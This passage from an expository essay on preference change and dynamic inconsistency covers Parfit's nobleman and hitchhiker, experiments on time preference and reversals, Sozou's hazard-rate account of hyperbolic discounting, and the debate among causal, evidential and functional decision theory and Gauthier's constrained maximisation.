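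Parfit agrees that someone who expects to grow wiser should give his future ideals more weight, because they will be better justified. But he adds that if a man can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will come from greater wisdom, he has in effect already changed his mind. The nobleman is still a fervent leftist at twenty, so he evidently doesn't expect to become a rightist by growing wiser. Some people's judgement also gets worse. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

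Deference makes more sense when a person doesn't know what he will come to want. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* compares two such decisions. In one, a traveller looking at a brochure late in the evening wants a €3,000 holiday but can't order it until morning. He can decide now to go to the agency first thing, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants the holiday. In the other, he is about to walk down a street of hawkers whose goods he thinks are not worth even €5. He can ignore the hawkers, or listen and risk being talked into buying.

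Spohn gives both decisions the same tree of choices, the same utilities at each point and the same even chance that the traveller's preference will flip. Yet he thinks it reasonable to sleep on the holiday decision but to ignore the hawkers. The two cases differ in whether the traveller regards his later state as better or worse for deciding.

If Spohn is right, no rule based only on utilities and probabilities can determine how to plan for changing values. Strotz's consistent planning suits some cases, while others call for what the philosopher Edward McClennen named resolute choice, in which the person settles his later decisions now. Spohn leaves open how to build the missing judgement into a formal model, and says there need be no objective fact about which state is better. The nobleman at twenty would call the change corruption, but at sixty he might well call it growing up. Under Spohn's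 proposal, a person's present self decides whether to defer to his later self.

He could compromise by giving both sets of values equal weight. Averaging the last two columns of the table gives −1 for a gift to the left only, 0 for no gifts, −2 for both gifts and −1 for a gift to the right only. The political gains and losses cancel, leaving only the money, so the best plan is to keep all of it. A gift to the left alone would be best only if he gave his youthful values more than two-thirds of the weight. This calculation works only if he can measure his values at twenty and at sixty on a common scale, which may not be possible.

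The compromise also has to last until the nobleman is sixty, when his leftist values will be in the past, and people seldom give much weight to what they used to want. Parfit, for example, most wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 until he was 24, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He expects most people to doubt that this past desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

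Suppose the nobleman weighs present and future values equally but at every age ignores past ones. At twenty he foresees that he will give to the right at sixty, and he doesn't sign, because the average is −1 if only the right gets money and −2 if both sides do. At sixty he gives to the right as expected. This is the outcome that he thought worst at twenty, and he reaches it because he took his future values into account at twenty but ignores his past ones at sixty.

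A modest person might still favour the compromise because he sees no reason to think his present ideals are more likely to be right than his future ones. Parfit replies that the same modesty should extend to other people's ideals. If the nobleman has no special reason to trust the ideals he holds at twenty, he should give equal weight to the ideals of everyone he thinks is as likely to be right as he is. He can't defend counting only the ideals he himself will hold during his life.

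### What the binding document does

The document in Parfit's story makes a difference only if the young man's ideals fade, because otherwise he would give the land away anyway. If they do fade, the document gives away land that he would by then choose to keep. His earlier values override his later ones, and the conflict between them remains unresolved.

The same would happen if Hedden's nobleman could bind himself completely. A contract that ruled out both gifts would leave him with 0 at each age instead of −2. But as Hedden notes, a young man who could control his later donations would give to the left and forbid the gift to the right. That combination is worth 2 to him at twenty and −4 at sixty. Two prisoners who could talk might agree not to betray each other, but the older nobleman can't bargain with the younger one, who has to decide about the contract forty years earlier.

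In Parfit's story, the document works only if the wife keeps her promise, and it isn't obvious that she must. Most people think that someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. This doesn't hold when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married. If his ideals were essential to that earlier self, then in her eyes the young man no longer exists, so nobody can release her.

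Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning proves too much. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance, because on Parfit's view a self can't bind other selves by its promises. The wife will also have changed over those twenty years, so her promise should have weakened too. Beck adds that if a change of self is like a death, she is now the young man's widow and can't give the consent that the document requires from a wife.

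Parfit leaves people some choice about when to speak of a new self, so he could answer that he was describing how the wife may reasonably see her marriage. That would explain her loyalty to the young man, but it would give the middle-aged man no reason to accept losing his land.

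## People who change their minds in experiments: changed tastes or new information

Parfit and Hedden could stipulate what the nobleman valued at each age, but an experimenter sees only what people choose. Those choices can change because people's utilities changed or because they learned something.

Suppose an experimenter asks 100 people on Monday whether they want fruit or a slice of cake on Friday. They all value the fruit at 5, fresh cake at 7 and stale cake at 0. Each person's slice has a 70 per cent chance of being fresh, so cake is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, and everyone chooses fruit. On Friday they can see the cake, and the experimenter lets them choose again. About 70 of them find that their slice is fresh and switch to cake. Every switch is from fruit to cake, even though everyone's utilities stayed fixed and everyone updated correctly.

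Another 100 people know on Monday that the cake will be fresh. For them, cake brings 8 units of pleasure on the day and 4 units of harm to their health later, while fruit brings 5 units of pleasure on the day. Seventy of them are quasi-hyperbolic discounters with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, and the other thirty don't discount at all. On Monday β applies to everything, so the seventy value fruit at 3 and cake at 2.4. On Friday β applies only to the later harm, so they value cake at 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 and fruit at 5, and they switch. The other thirty value cake at 4 and keep the fruit. The experimenter's records for these 100 people look the same as those for the earlier group.

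Only the second group includes dynamically inconsistent people. The first group chose fruit on Monday because the experimenter made them name a single snack, whether the cake turned out to be fresh or stale. If they could have named a snack for each case, they would have chosen cake if it was fresh and fruit if it was stale, and they would have kept to that plan. It is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4.

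### Fruit a week ahead, chocolate on the day

*Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) describes a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. People chose between junk food (chocolate or beer nuts) and fruit (an apple or a banana) a week before they would eat it, and could choose again immediately beforehand. In 200 pairs of choices, people picked fruit 99 times in advance and 34 times on the day. They changed their minds 75 times, 70 of them from fruit to junk food.

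Of the 50 people who were hungry both times they chose, 11 picked fruit in advance, compared with 37 of the 50 who were full both times. But changes in hunger can't fully explain the switching, because 23 of the 50 who were full both times still went from fruit to junk food.

The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting. Read and colleagues point out that this assumes junk food gives more immediate pleasure and fruit more long-term benefit, neither of which the experiment measured. They draw an analogy with a diner who keeps booking a table at a Thai restaurant and then goes to a Greek one. Nobody would call him a hyperbolic discounter without evidence that the rewards of Greek food come sooner.

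They also reinterpret a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, which other researchers had cited as evidence of hyperbolic discounting. Many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds once labour became painful. Almost all of them were first-time mothers, who may not have known how much it would hurt. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. If being close to the pain had been enough to change how women weighed it, the experienced mothers should have switched too.

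### Choices in one session and choices weeks apart

Many experiments compare people's choices at different delays without giving anyone the chance to abandon a plan. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, and varied the delays. As both delays got shorter, 34 of the 36 switched from preferring the larger reward to preferring the smaller. Keren and Roelofsma (1995) offered a smaller reward and a larger one that came four weeks later. The smaller reward was preferred by 37 per cent of people when it was 26 weeks away and by 82 per cent when it was available immediately.

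These are large failures of stationarity, but they don't show anyone breaking a plan. Read and colleagues give the example of a boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He would rather have $100 now than $110 in four weeks, because the larger sum would come too late for a present. Although he would also rather have $110 in 30 weeks than $100 in 26, he has no plan that he is going to break.

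To find out whether people break their plans, an experimenter has to ask them about the same dated rewards twice. In 1983, Ainslie and Haendel asked 23 patients in a substance abuse programme to choose between a sum on Friday and 25 per cent more on the following Monday. When the patients could choose again on Friday, most of those who changed their minds moved to the earlier sum. Sayman and Öncüler used nearly the same design in 2009 with 38 business students, and most of the changes were to the later sum. Read and colleagues suspect that participants in both studies influenced each other, since they met daily. Recovering addicts may have encouraged each other to have money for the weekend, while business students may have encouraged each other to take the better return.

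They ran their own two experiments by email so that people chose alone. In the first, 128 people answered on four successive Tuesdays, choosing between sums such as £20 within a day and £21 a week later. Each week, one participant in fifteen received a sum they had chosen. In the second, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later, they had an unexpected chance to change their answer. The table counts changes of mind, with junk food treated as the sooner reward in the snack experiment.

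| Experiment | Changed to the sooner reward | Changed to the later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Ainslie and Haendel, patients | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler, business students | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | 19 | 20 |

The first email experiment also included a single-session test. On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent of people took the smaller sum when it was available within a day, but only 38 or 39 per cent took it when both sums were further off. As a group, they therefore violated stationarity in the direction hyperbolic discounting predicts. Over the following weeks, however, they were about as likely to become more patient as less patient.

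When asked why, many who switched to the earlier certificate mentioned a change in their circumstances. One woman had given notice at her job and felt short of money. Another had realised that her husband's birthday was coming up. But some participants described a change in how strongly they felt. A woman who chose the $20 both times wrote that it was much more attractive when she could have it within the hour.

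### Three properties measured separately

Halevy measured stationarity, time invariance and time consistency in the same group of first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He found the smallest payment for which each student would wait an extra week instead of taking $100. In week 0, the students answered first about an immediate $100 and then about $100 in week 4. In week 4, they answered a third time, about the $100 that had now become immediate. If the first two answers match, that indicates stationarity; if the first and third match, time invariance; and if the second and third match, time consistency. Any two of these properties imply the other, so each student has all three, exactly one or none.

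| Properties satisfied | Students (of 117) |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
| Time consistent only | 15 |
| Stationary only | 25 |
| Time invariant only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

Of these 117 students, 56 (48 per cent) were time consistent. Counting answers within a dollar of each other as equal raises the figure to almost 60 per cent. A single-session experiment would have misclassified 40 students, because 15 violated stationarity but kept to their ranking and 25 satisfied it but later changed their ranking. Only three matched the textbook hyperbolic discounter, who is time invariant and more impatient about immediate rewards. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, but Halevy found no statistically significant difference from an even split. Another 59 students, who were not told beforehand that they would choose again, gave similar results.

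Halevy's test of time consistency compares rankings, so it doesn't separate a change in utilities from learning. In the main experiment, 25 students chose every immediate payment on at least one of the $100 lists that offered one. Of the 37 students who became less patient, 18 were in this group. Halevy suspects that these 25 students were short of cash. A student who finds in week 4 that she has no money for groceries has learned something about her circumstances, but she may value a dollar when she has no money exactly as she did before.

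### What choices alone can rule out

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that economists usually can't measure how inconsistent people are by recording how they revise their choices, as economists had hoped to do, without further assumptions. They first circulated the result as a working paper in 2021, and no published reply seems to have appeared yet.

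They imagine an economist with ideal data, who knows how a person ranks some options in advance, at time 0, and the exact probability of each ranking the person might have later, at time 1. The ranking at time 1 can vary with her mood, her hunger or any news she has received, and each such condition is called a state. The person is a time-consistent expected utility maximiser if each option can be given a utility in each state so that she ranks the options by those utilities in every state, and by their average across states at time 0.

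Their main theorem applies when the person is never indifferent at time 1 and her rankings at that time are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, such as the amount of money to spend today, and that no option ranks below both an option on its left and an option on its right in the same state. If the economist sees her whole ranking at time 0, the only pattern that contradicts time consistency is a pair of options that she ranks one way at time 0 and the opposite way at time 1 in every possible state. Without such a pair, some set of utilities fits her choices.

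The reason is easy to see with two options, over which preferences are always single-peaked. Suppose someone chooses fruit over cake in advance and has probability p of still preferring it on the day. When she prefers cake, it gives her 1 more unit of utility than fruit. When she prefers fruit, it gives her M more units than cake. Fruit is then better on average if p × M is greater than 1 − p, which is true for any p above zero if M is large enough. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, p is 0.2 and M is 5, because one day in five the person feels disgustingly full and can't face the unhealthy snack. Fruit gives her 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 more units on average, so she plans to have it, but she changes her mind four times out of five.

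If p were 0.01, M would have to exceed 99, which is hard to believe for a snack. But that is a judgement about how strongly people care about fruit, which their choices between the two snacks don't reveal.

Without single-peakedness, an economist can sometimes reject time consistency even though no pair of options reverses in every state. Suppose a diner's ranking of four dishes on the day, from best to worst, will be A C B D, B C A D or A D B C. In all three states, the utilities of A and B add up to more than those of C and D, so the same is true of their averages across states. But if she ranked the dishes C A D B in advance, the average utilities of C and D would have to add up to more than those of A and B, because C beats A and D beats B. No utilities can satisfy both conditions. Yet the only pair she ranks the same way in every state is A above D, and she ranks A above D in advance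 too.

The theorem weakens the usual interpretation of the snack experiment. Strack and Taubinsky suppose that everyone has the preferences in their example, but that 35 per cent of people don't know in advance which state they will be in and 65 per cent do. Everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second plan to have the healthy snack, which is 48 per cent of people overall. On the day, 20 per cent choose it, and no one switches to it. These figures are close to the 49 and 17 per cent in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment.

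Richer choices don't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a person plans to spend half of her resources in each of two periods. When the first period comes, she spends either 5/7 or 1/3 of them, with equal probability. Her utility from spending is logarithmic, multiplied in each period by a random factor that averages 1. If she learns each factor only when its period begins, her choices imply that β is 2/3, a strong bias towards the present. If she learns it one period ahead, they imply that β is 1.2, a bias towards the future. If she learns something about both periods at once, β can be 1, which means no bias. In an appendix to the published paper, Strack and Taubinsky show for a similar case that the average revision depends on the sum of log β and a term for what the person learned, so an economist who observes only the average can't tell how much each contributed.

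Few earlier experiments found reversals that happened with certainty, so most of them can't reject time consistency on their own. This affects studies of snacks, video rentals, food deliveries and how people divide work between dates. Even a reversal that happened with certainty would not prove that the person's utilities had changed, because Strack and Taubinsky require her to forecast her states correctly. Someone who always underestimates how long a task will take also fails their test, and so may someone for whom resisting temptation takes effort.

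They do describe a way to measure inconsistency by having people price their preferences in something whose value doesn't vary with the state. Suppose the cake eaters bid with money that they will receive or pay a month later, and that each unit of it has a utility of 1. In the first group, people would bid 0.1 for fruit over cake on Monday. On Friday, those with fresh cake would bid 2 for cake and those with stale cake would bid 5 for fruit, so the average bid would still be 0.1 for fruit. In the second group, everyone would bid 1 for fruit on Monday, but on Friday the seventy discounters would bid 1 for cake. The method fails if the value of money changes unpredictably, as it would for a student who has run out of cash.

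In 2021, Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test of whether someone's purchases fit the model of a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show that the test is too lax, so passing it is weaker evidence for the model than it seemed.

Learning is a less likely explanation when people state a whole policy in advance. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025) draws on brokerage data and a series of experiments. People planned to keep taking risks after a gain and to stop after a loss, but then did the reverse. Since the plan already covered both outcomes, learning which one had occurred gave them no reason to abandon it. More people also accepted the risk when they could commit to their plan. Impatience isn't the obvious cause. Nor is a change in tastes, because people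 who don't maximise expected utility can abandon such plans even when their tastes stay the same.

### A hyperbolic curve without reversals

Sozou (1998) showed in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* that a person can have exactly the same discount curve as a hyperbolic discounter and still keep to every plan. He considered rewards that may disappear before they arrive, as when a debtor defaults. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that someone who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a reward if she waits should value it at 60 per cent of what it would be worth now, even if she is not at all impatient.

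Suppose the risk per day, or hazard rate, is a constant λ. The reward then survives t days with probability e^(−λt), which is an exponential discount curve. But suppose she doesn't know λ, and her credences over its possible values follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Its density at λ is (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). To find the weight of a delay of t days, she averages the survival probability over all values of λ from zero to infinity:

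weight of t = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is the formula of the man who took $100 on day 10 instead of waiting for $150.

Now suppose T days pass and the reward is still there. A high hazard rate would probably have destroyed it by now, so she lowers her estimate. Conditioning multiplies the density at each λ by e^(−λT), which leaves an exponential distribution with a mean of k/(1 + kT). Her weight for a further delay of s days becomes

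1 / (1 + ks/(1 + kT)) = (1 + kT) / (1 + k(T + s))

When she compares two future dates, the factor 1 + kT cancels, so the weight of day 11 relative to day 10 is (1 + 10k)/(1 + 11k), whichever day she judges from. With k = 1, it is 11/12.

| Day of judging | Her mean hazard rate | Her weight of day 11 relative to day 10 | The discounter's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
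| 9 | 1/10 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

On day 0 the two people would answer every question in a single-session experiment the same way. On day 10 the discounter takes the $100 while she waits for the $150, like the woman in the earlier example who kept his day-0 ratios. In Sozou's model she has a reason to violate time invariance in this way, because she evaluates the same choice differently after seeing the promise hold for ten days. Her waiting doesn't affect whether the promise holds, so the sum over observations separates as it did for the umbrella owner.

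Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, generalised the result. A Bayesian who discounts both for risk and for time itself keeps to her plans if and only if her discounting for time is exponential, whatever form the risk takes. He also gave an example in which some promises are reliable and others worthless. Suppose she thinks a promise has a 40 per cent chance of being worthless, and her δ is 0.95. Her weight for a reward n days away is then 0.6 × 0.95ⁿ, the same as that of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.6. But if the $100 is there on day 10, she concludes that the promise was reliable, values the $150 at $142.50 and waits. Some of the 15 students who violated stationarity but kept to their ranking may have reasoned this way about the experimenter.

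In a later version, Cavatorta and Groom (2019) also separate doubts about whether a payoff will arrive from pure time preference, and show that such doubts alone can make the discount rate fall as the delay grows. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* divides Sozou's explanation into two claims: that people's credence in getting a reward falls hyperbolically with the delay, and that they value the reward at its expected value. The second claim rules out a dislike of waiting, so evidence of such a dislike would count against the explanation even if the first claim were true.

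Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model doesn't explain the reversals that interest most economists. In February, people would rather do seven hours of work on their taxes on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives they put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin think someone who reasons as Sozou describes would instead grow more determined to do the work early. In the calculation above, her relative weights stay fixed because a single risk covers both dates, but she doesn't put the work off on either account.

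In their own model, learning can lead to a switch. A blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 120 and should ripen on day 15. Either may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit first. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate for crows is 0.1 a day and that each bush starts with a 5 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. On day 0 the blackberries are worth 53 and the raspberries 50. If by day 8 nothing has ripened and no crows have come, the blackberries are worth 75 and the raspberries 83. The bird has learned that neither bush ripened early, which matters more for the blackberries because they are still a week from their due date. It would do best to switch, and a bird that could plan on day 0 would have included the switch in its policy.

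Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to choosing between rewards with uncertain dates, so that they don't have to calculate which to choose. An animal with these urges may also switch when the dates are certain and there is nothing to learn, in which case it is inconsistent. Dasgupta and Maskin cite experiments from 1972 in which pigeons learned to commit themselves in advance to the larger, later reward.

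## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying for a ride that is already over

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises her a large reward when they reach his home, because he can't pay her yet. He can't lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what he calls never self-denying, meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would only make him poorer, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger can tell, and she leaves him there for the night.

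Parfit used the case to test the Self-interest Theory. The man applies the theory correctly, yet his life goes worse than if he had been trustworthy, because the stranger would then have driven him home. Deciding to pay would be in his interest, but Parfit argues that he can't do so, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do, and the man knows that he won't pay.

Later versions put the traveller's life at stake. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (Yudkowsky 2016), the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying fleeting facial expressions and is extremely good at judging honesty from them. He and the traveller are both selfish, and he asks her whether she can honestly say that she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) specifies that the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy and that dying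 in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

### What each policy is worth

In this example, dying is worth $0 to the traveller and reaching the city with all her money is worth $1,000,000. Her policy is either to pay once she is in the city or to refuse. The driver takes her only if he predicts that she will pay, and his predictions are right 99 per cent of the time whichever policy she has.

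value of paying = 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010

value of refusing = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

So paying is the better policy ex ante, by $979,010. The driver could be a much poorer judge of faces without changing this result.

| Driver's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 989,010 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 899,100 | 100,000 |
| 60% | 599,400 | 400,000 |
| 50% | 499,500 | 500,000 |

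The policies tie when the accuracy a satisfies a × 999,000 = (1 − a) × 1,000,000, which gives about 50.03 per cent.

Once she is in the city, the driver's accuracy no longer matters, because she survives whether or not she pays. Refusing leaves her $1,000 better off, with 1,000,000 rather than 999,000. If she refuses, she is dynamically inconsistent, because in the desert she would have committed herself to paying.

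The reversal has the same structure as the one with the neighbour who lent umbrellas only to people who would return them. In the sum over observations, the chance of observing the city is 0.99 under the policy of paying and 0.01 under the policy of not paying. Once in the city, the traveller compares 999,000 with 1,000,000 without multiplying each by its chance.

### Her wants stay the same

The traveller can get the ride and keep her money, get the ride and pay, or die. She values these outcomes at 1,000,000, 999,000 and 0, both in the desert and in the city. Even in the desert, she would most like to get the ride without paying. Her utilities do not change, unlike those of the discounter and the nobleman.

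In the city she knows that the ride has taken place, but that knowledge alone would not change her plan. If the driver is right only half the time, her chance of reaching the city is one half whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. Refusing is then already the better policy in the desert, by $500, and she carries it out when she arrives. With the accurate driver, she learns the same fact on arrival, but her chance of arriving depended on whether she would pay.

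Binding herself to pay would raise her expected payoff in the desert from 10,000 to 989,010. Once in the city, she would pay up to $1,000 to undo the commitment. On day 10, the discounter would also have paid to escape his precommitment, though in his case because his discount weights had shifted.

### Promises, reputation and gratitude

Most people would pay the driver for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. To exclude those reasons, Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, requires that the traveller not care about keeping promises or rewarding people who help her. He also requires that she cannot bind herself in the desert and that the driver cannot impose a penalty of $1,000 or more.

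Any of these would change the problem. Suppose that breaking her word would trouble the traveller as much as losing $1,500. Refusing would then be worth 998,500 in the city, less than the 999,000 from paying, so she would pay and there would be no inconsistency. The same would be true if the driver could do $1,500 of damage to her reputation. If she felt no gratitude in the desert but a great deal on arrival, her utilities would change in a way that happened to make her keep to her plan.

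In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) removes the same motives from an example he adapted from Hume. Two farmers would each do better by harvesting together than alone, and one farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's. The farmer with the earlier crop is indifferent to his neighbour and is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet his old neighbours. Once he had received help, he would have nothing to gain by returning it. His neighbour foresees this, so each harvests alone. Gauthier uses the word "assurance" instead of "promise" to keep moral duties out of the argument.

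Since real people have these motives, their willingness to pay is weak evidence of what a selfish agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with open boxes, which has the same structure. They suggest that the difference may be due to the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer.

Greene also argues that lie detection is only a substitute for what the case needs. The driver cares whether the traveller will pay, and her present beliefs and intentions matter to him only as evidence of whether she will. A naive traveller, like the naive discounter, might sincerely expect to pay, pass the lie test and then refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this possibility by assuming that the traveller knows what she would do in the city. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver asks whether the traveller is trying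 to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another later. Each version requires the driver to predict reliably whether she will pay.

### How CDT and EDT agents reason in the city

An agent who follows causal decision theory considers what paying would cause. Paying can't affect whether the driver picks her up, since he already has, and its only relevant effect is the loss of $1,000, so she refuses. As in Newcomb's problem, she would gladly have bound herself beforehand. If she can't, she knows before the ride that she would refuse to pay and can't honestly say otherwise, so the driver will almost certainly leave her behind.

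An agent who follows evidential decision theory does no better, although she kept to her plan in Newcomb's problem with a closed box. In the desert, her probability of rescue is 0.99 conditional on a policy of paying and 0.01 conditional on a policy of refusing, so she favours paying. In the city, both probabilities are 1, so paying is no longer evidence that she will be rescued, and she too keeps the $1,000. This reversal is consistent with Huttegger and Rothfus's lemma because she gains new information when she arrives.

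Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce regard this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because, by causal decision theory's own standard, a follower who gets the chance should modify herself to stop using it in future problems of this kind. They think this makes the theory a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

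### Making oneself irrational

Parfit thinks the case does not refute the Self-interest Theory. The theory implies that the traveller should make herself trustworthy if she can, because that would be better for her. It also implies that paying once she is home would be irrational. Parfit sees no contradiction between these two claims, and supports this view with an example based on the work of Thomas Schelling.

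An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If he does open it, the robber will probably kill them all to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and he begs the robber to go on torturing him. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. He argues that it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, even though acting on it is still irrational.

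He denies only that the usefulness of being trustworthy is a reason to keep a costly promise. There may be other reasons, so he doesn't claim to have shown that keeping one is always irrational.

On this view the traveller's survival depends on whether she has some drug, hypnotist or habit that will change her. If she has none, she probably dies, though nothing in the city would have stopped her from using a cash machine. A defender could say that she did as well as a rational person can. Gauthier answers that being rational, unlike being a bad liar, doesn't limit what someone is able to do. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her according to her reasons. If those reasons come from the aim that her life should go well, it is troubling that successfully acting on them predictably makes her life go worse. But Gauthier finds no formal inconsistency in the position he attacks, and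 claims only that there is a better account of how an agent's aim gives her reasons.

### Acting on a beneficial disposition

Gauthier had proposed such an account in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, where he called it constrained maximisation. MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*. It is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards others who have it, because having it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with them. Once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

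In his 1994 paper Gauthier applies the idea to ways of deliberating. He judges them by how well a person's life goes if she uses them, counting the acts they make possible as well as the acts they recommend. Deliberation that will end in paying lets a traveller sincerely assure the driver that she will pay, which she couldn't do if it would end in refusing. So that way of deliberating is rational, and so is paying, even though she knows by then that refusing would leave her richer.

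He thinks people should honour an assurance only if they expect this to leave them better off than if they had given none. MacIntosh (2022) lists the matching principle about intentions, that it is never rational to act on one if this would leave one's life worse than never having formed it. Once in the city, the traveller pays, because paying leaves her with 999,000 and she would have died if she had given no assurance. But if she learns on arrival that another driver was about to offer her a free ride, she may refuse, because paying would leave her worse off than if she had given no assurance. She should still pay if she learns only that her driver would have accepted $500, because offering $1,000 was far better than offering nothing.

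Parfit and Gauthier therefore agree that the traveller should be disposed to pay, but disagree about whether paying is rational. This affects what she should do if she could drop the disposition on arrival and nobody had foreseen it. Under the Self-interest Theory, she should drop it and keep the money. Gauthier thinks she would still have sufficient reason to pay.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a case about threats. He imagines himself on a desert island with a man who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. Neither can deceive the other. Parfit makes himself someone who ignores all threats, expecting this to end them. In a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut, and he will carry out the threat.

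Gauthier at first held that it is rational for people to act on a disposition if they had good reason to expect that acquiring it would improve their lives. That would require Parfit to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier then allowed people to abandon a disposition that they know has made their lives worse. In response, Parfit changes the story so that ignoring a threat saved his life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. His disposition has still done him more good than harm, so even the revised principle implies that he should die rather than give up a coconut, even though he could soon be free.

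Gauthier could avoid Parfit's objection by saying that it is rational to act only on dispositions that are beneficial to have at the time of acting. But then he could not justify paying the driver, because the trustworthiness that helped the traveller so much in the desert costs her $1,000 once she is in the city. The objection is hard to answer because Gauthier needs past benefits to justify paying the driver without also justifying death over the coconut. The 1994 test doesn't obviously help, since in the revised story Parfit would already have died if he had never formed the intention to ignore threats. Gauthier concedes that, because people deliberate from different points in time, no account can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will always make one's life go as well as possible.

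### Choosing the output of a function

Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that the traveller should pay, but they argue from their functional decision theory (FDT) rather than from the rationality of her disposition. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs include her beliefs and observations, and asks which output would have the best results.

Other things can depend on the same output. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. A driver who works out what the traveller would do in the city is, in effect, doing the same calculation that she will do there, with some chance of error. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When the FDT agent supposes that her function outputs "refuse" in the city, she must also suppose that the driver probably predicted this and left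 her to die. She therefore compares 10,000 with 989,010, and pays.

She does this while standing in the city. A CDT agent there holds the driver's forecast fixed, and an EDT agent conditions on having arrived. The FDT agent uses the sight of the city to identify which output she is choosing, namely what to do on arrival, but not to exclude the desert from her calculation. So her choice in this case is updateless. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) puts her reasoning, paying costs $1,000, but if she would not pay, the driver would probably have left her in the desert. Under Greene's own theory, inceptive maximisation, agents also pay, because they follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning.

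Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had done so, without having to bind oneself. They support this mainly with results, since FDT agents usually get the ride and the others usually don't. Someone who accepts Parfit's distinction will answer that this shows only that being an FDT agent is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that predictors of this kind reward an act, not a style of reasoning, so anyone who predictably pays can benefit. That shows that the case is fair to everyone, but the traveller still gains nothing by paying that she doesn't already have.

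The theory also has a technical gap, which its inventors call its main drawback. Logic determines what a function outputs for a given input, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to some other number. The inventors have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition. They also have no general method for finding out from observation what depends on an agent's decision function.

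The hitchhiker case can't be settled without such a method. Suppose the driver ignores faces and judges travellers by accent, because 99 per cent of people with a certain accent have paid him in the past. The traveller's accent doesn't depend on how she reasons about the $1,000, so under FDT the link is a mere correlation and she should refuse to pay. If he instead works out her reasoning from her answers, she should pay. A real driver might use both kinds of clue, and FDT doesn't yet include a way to calculate how much of his forecast depends on her decision.

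## A central bank tempted to break its inflation promise

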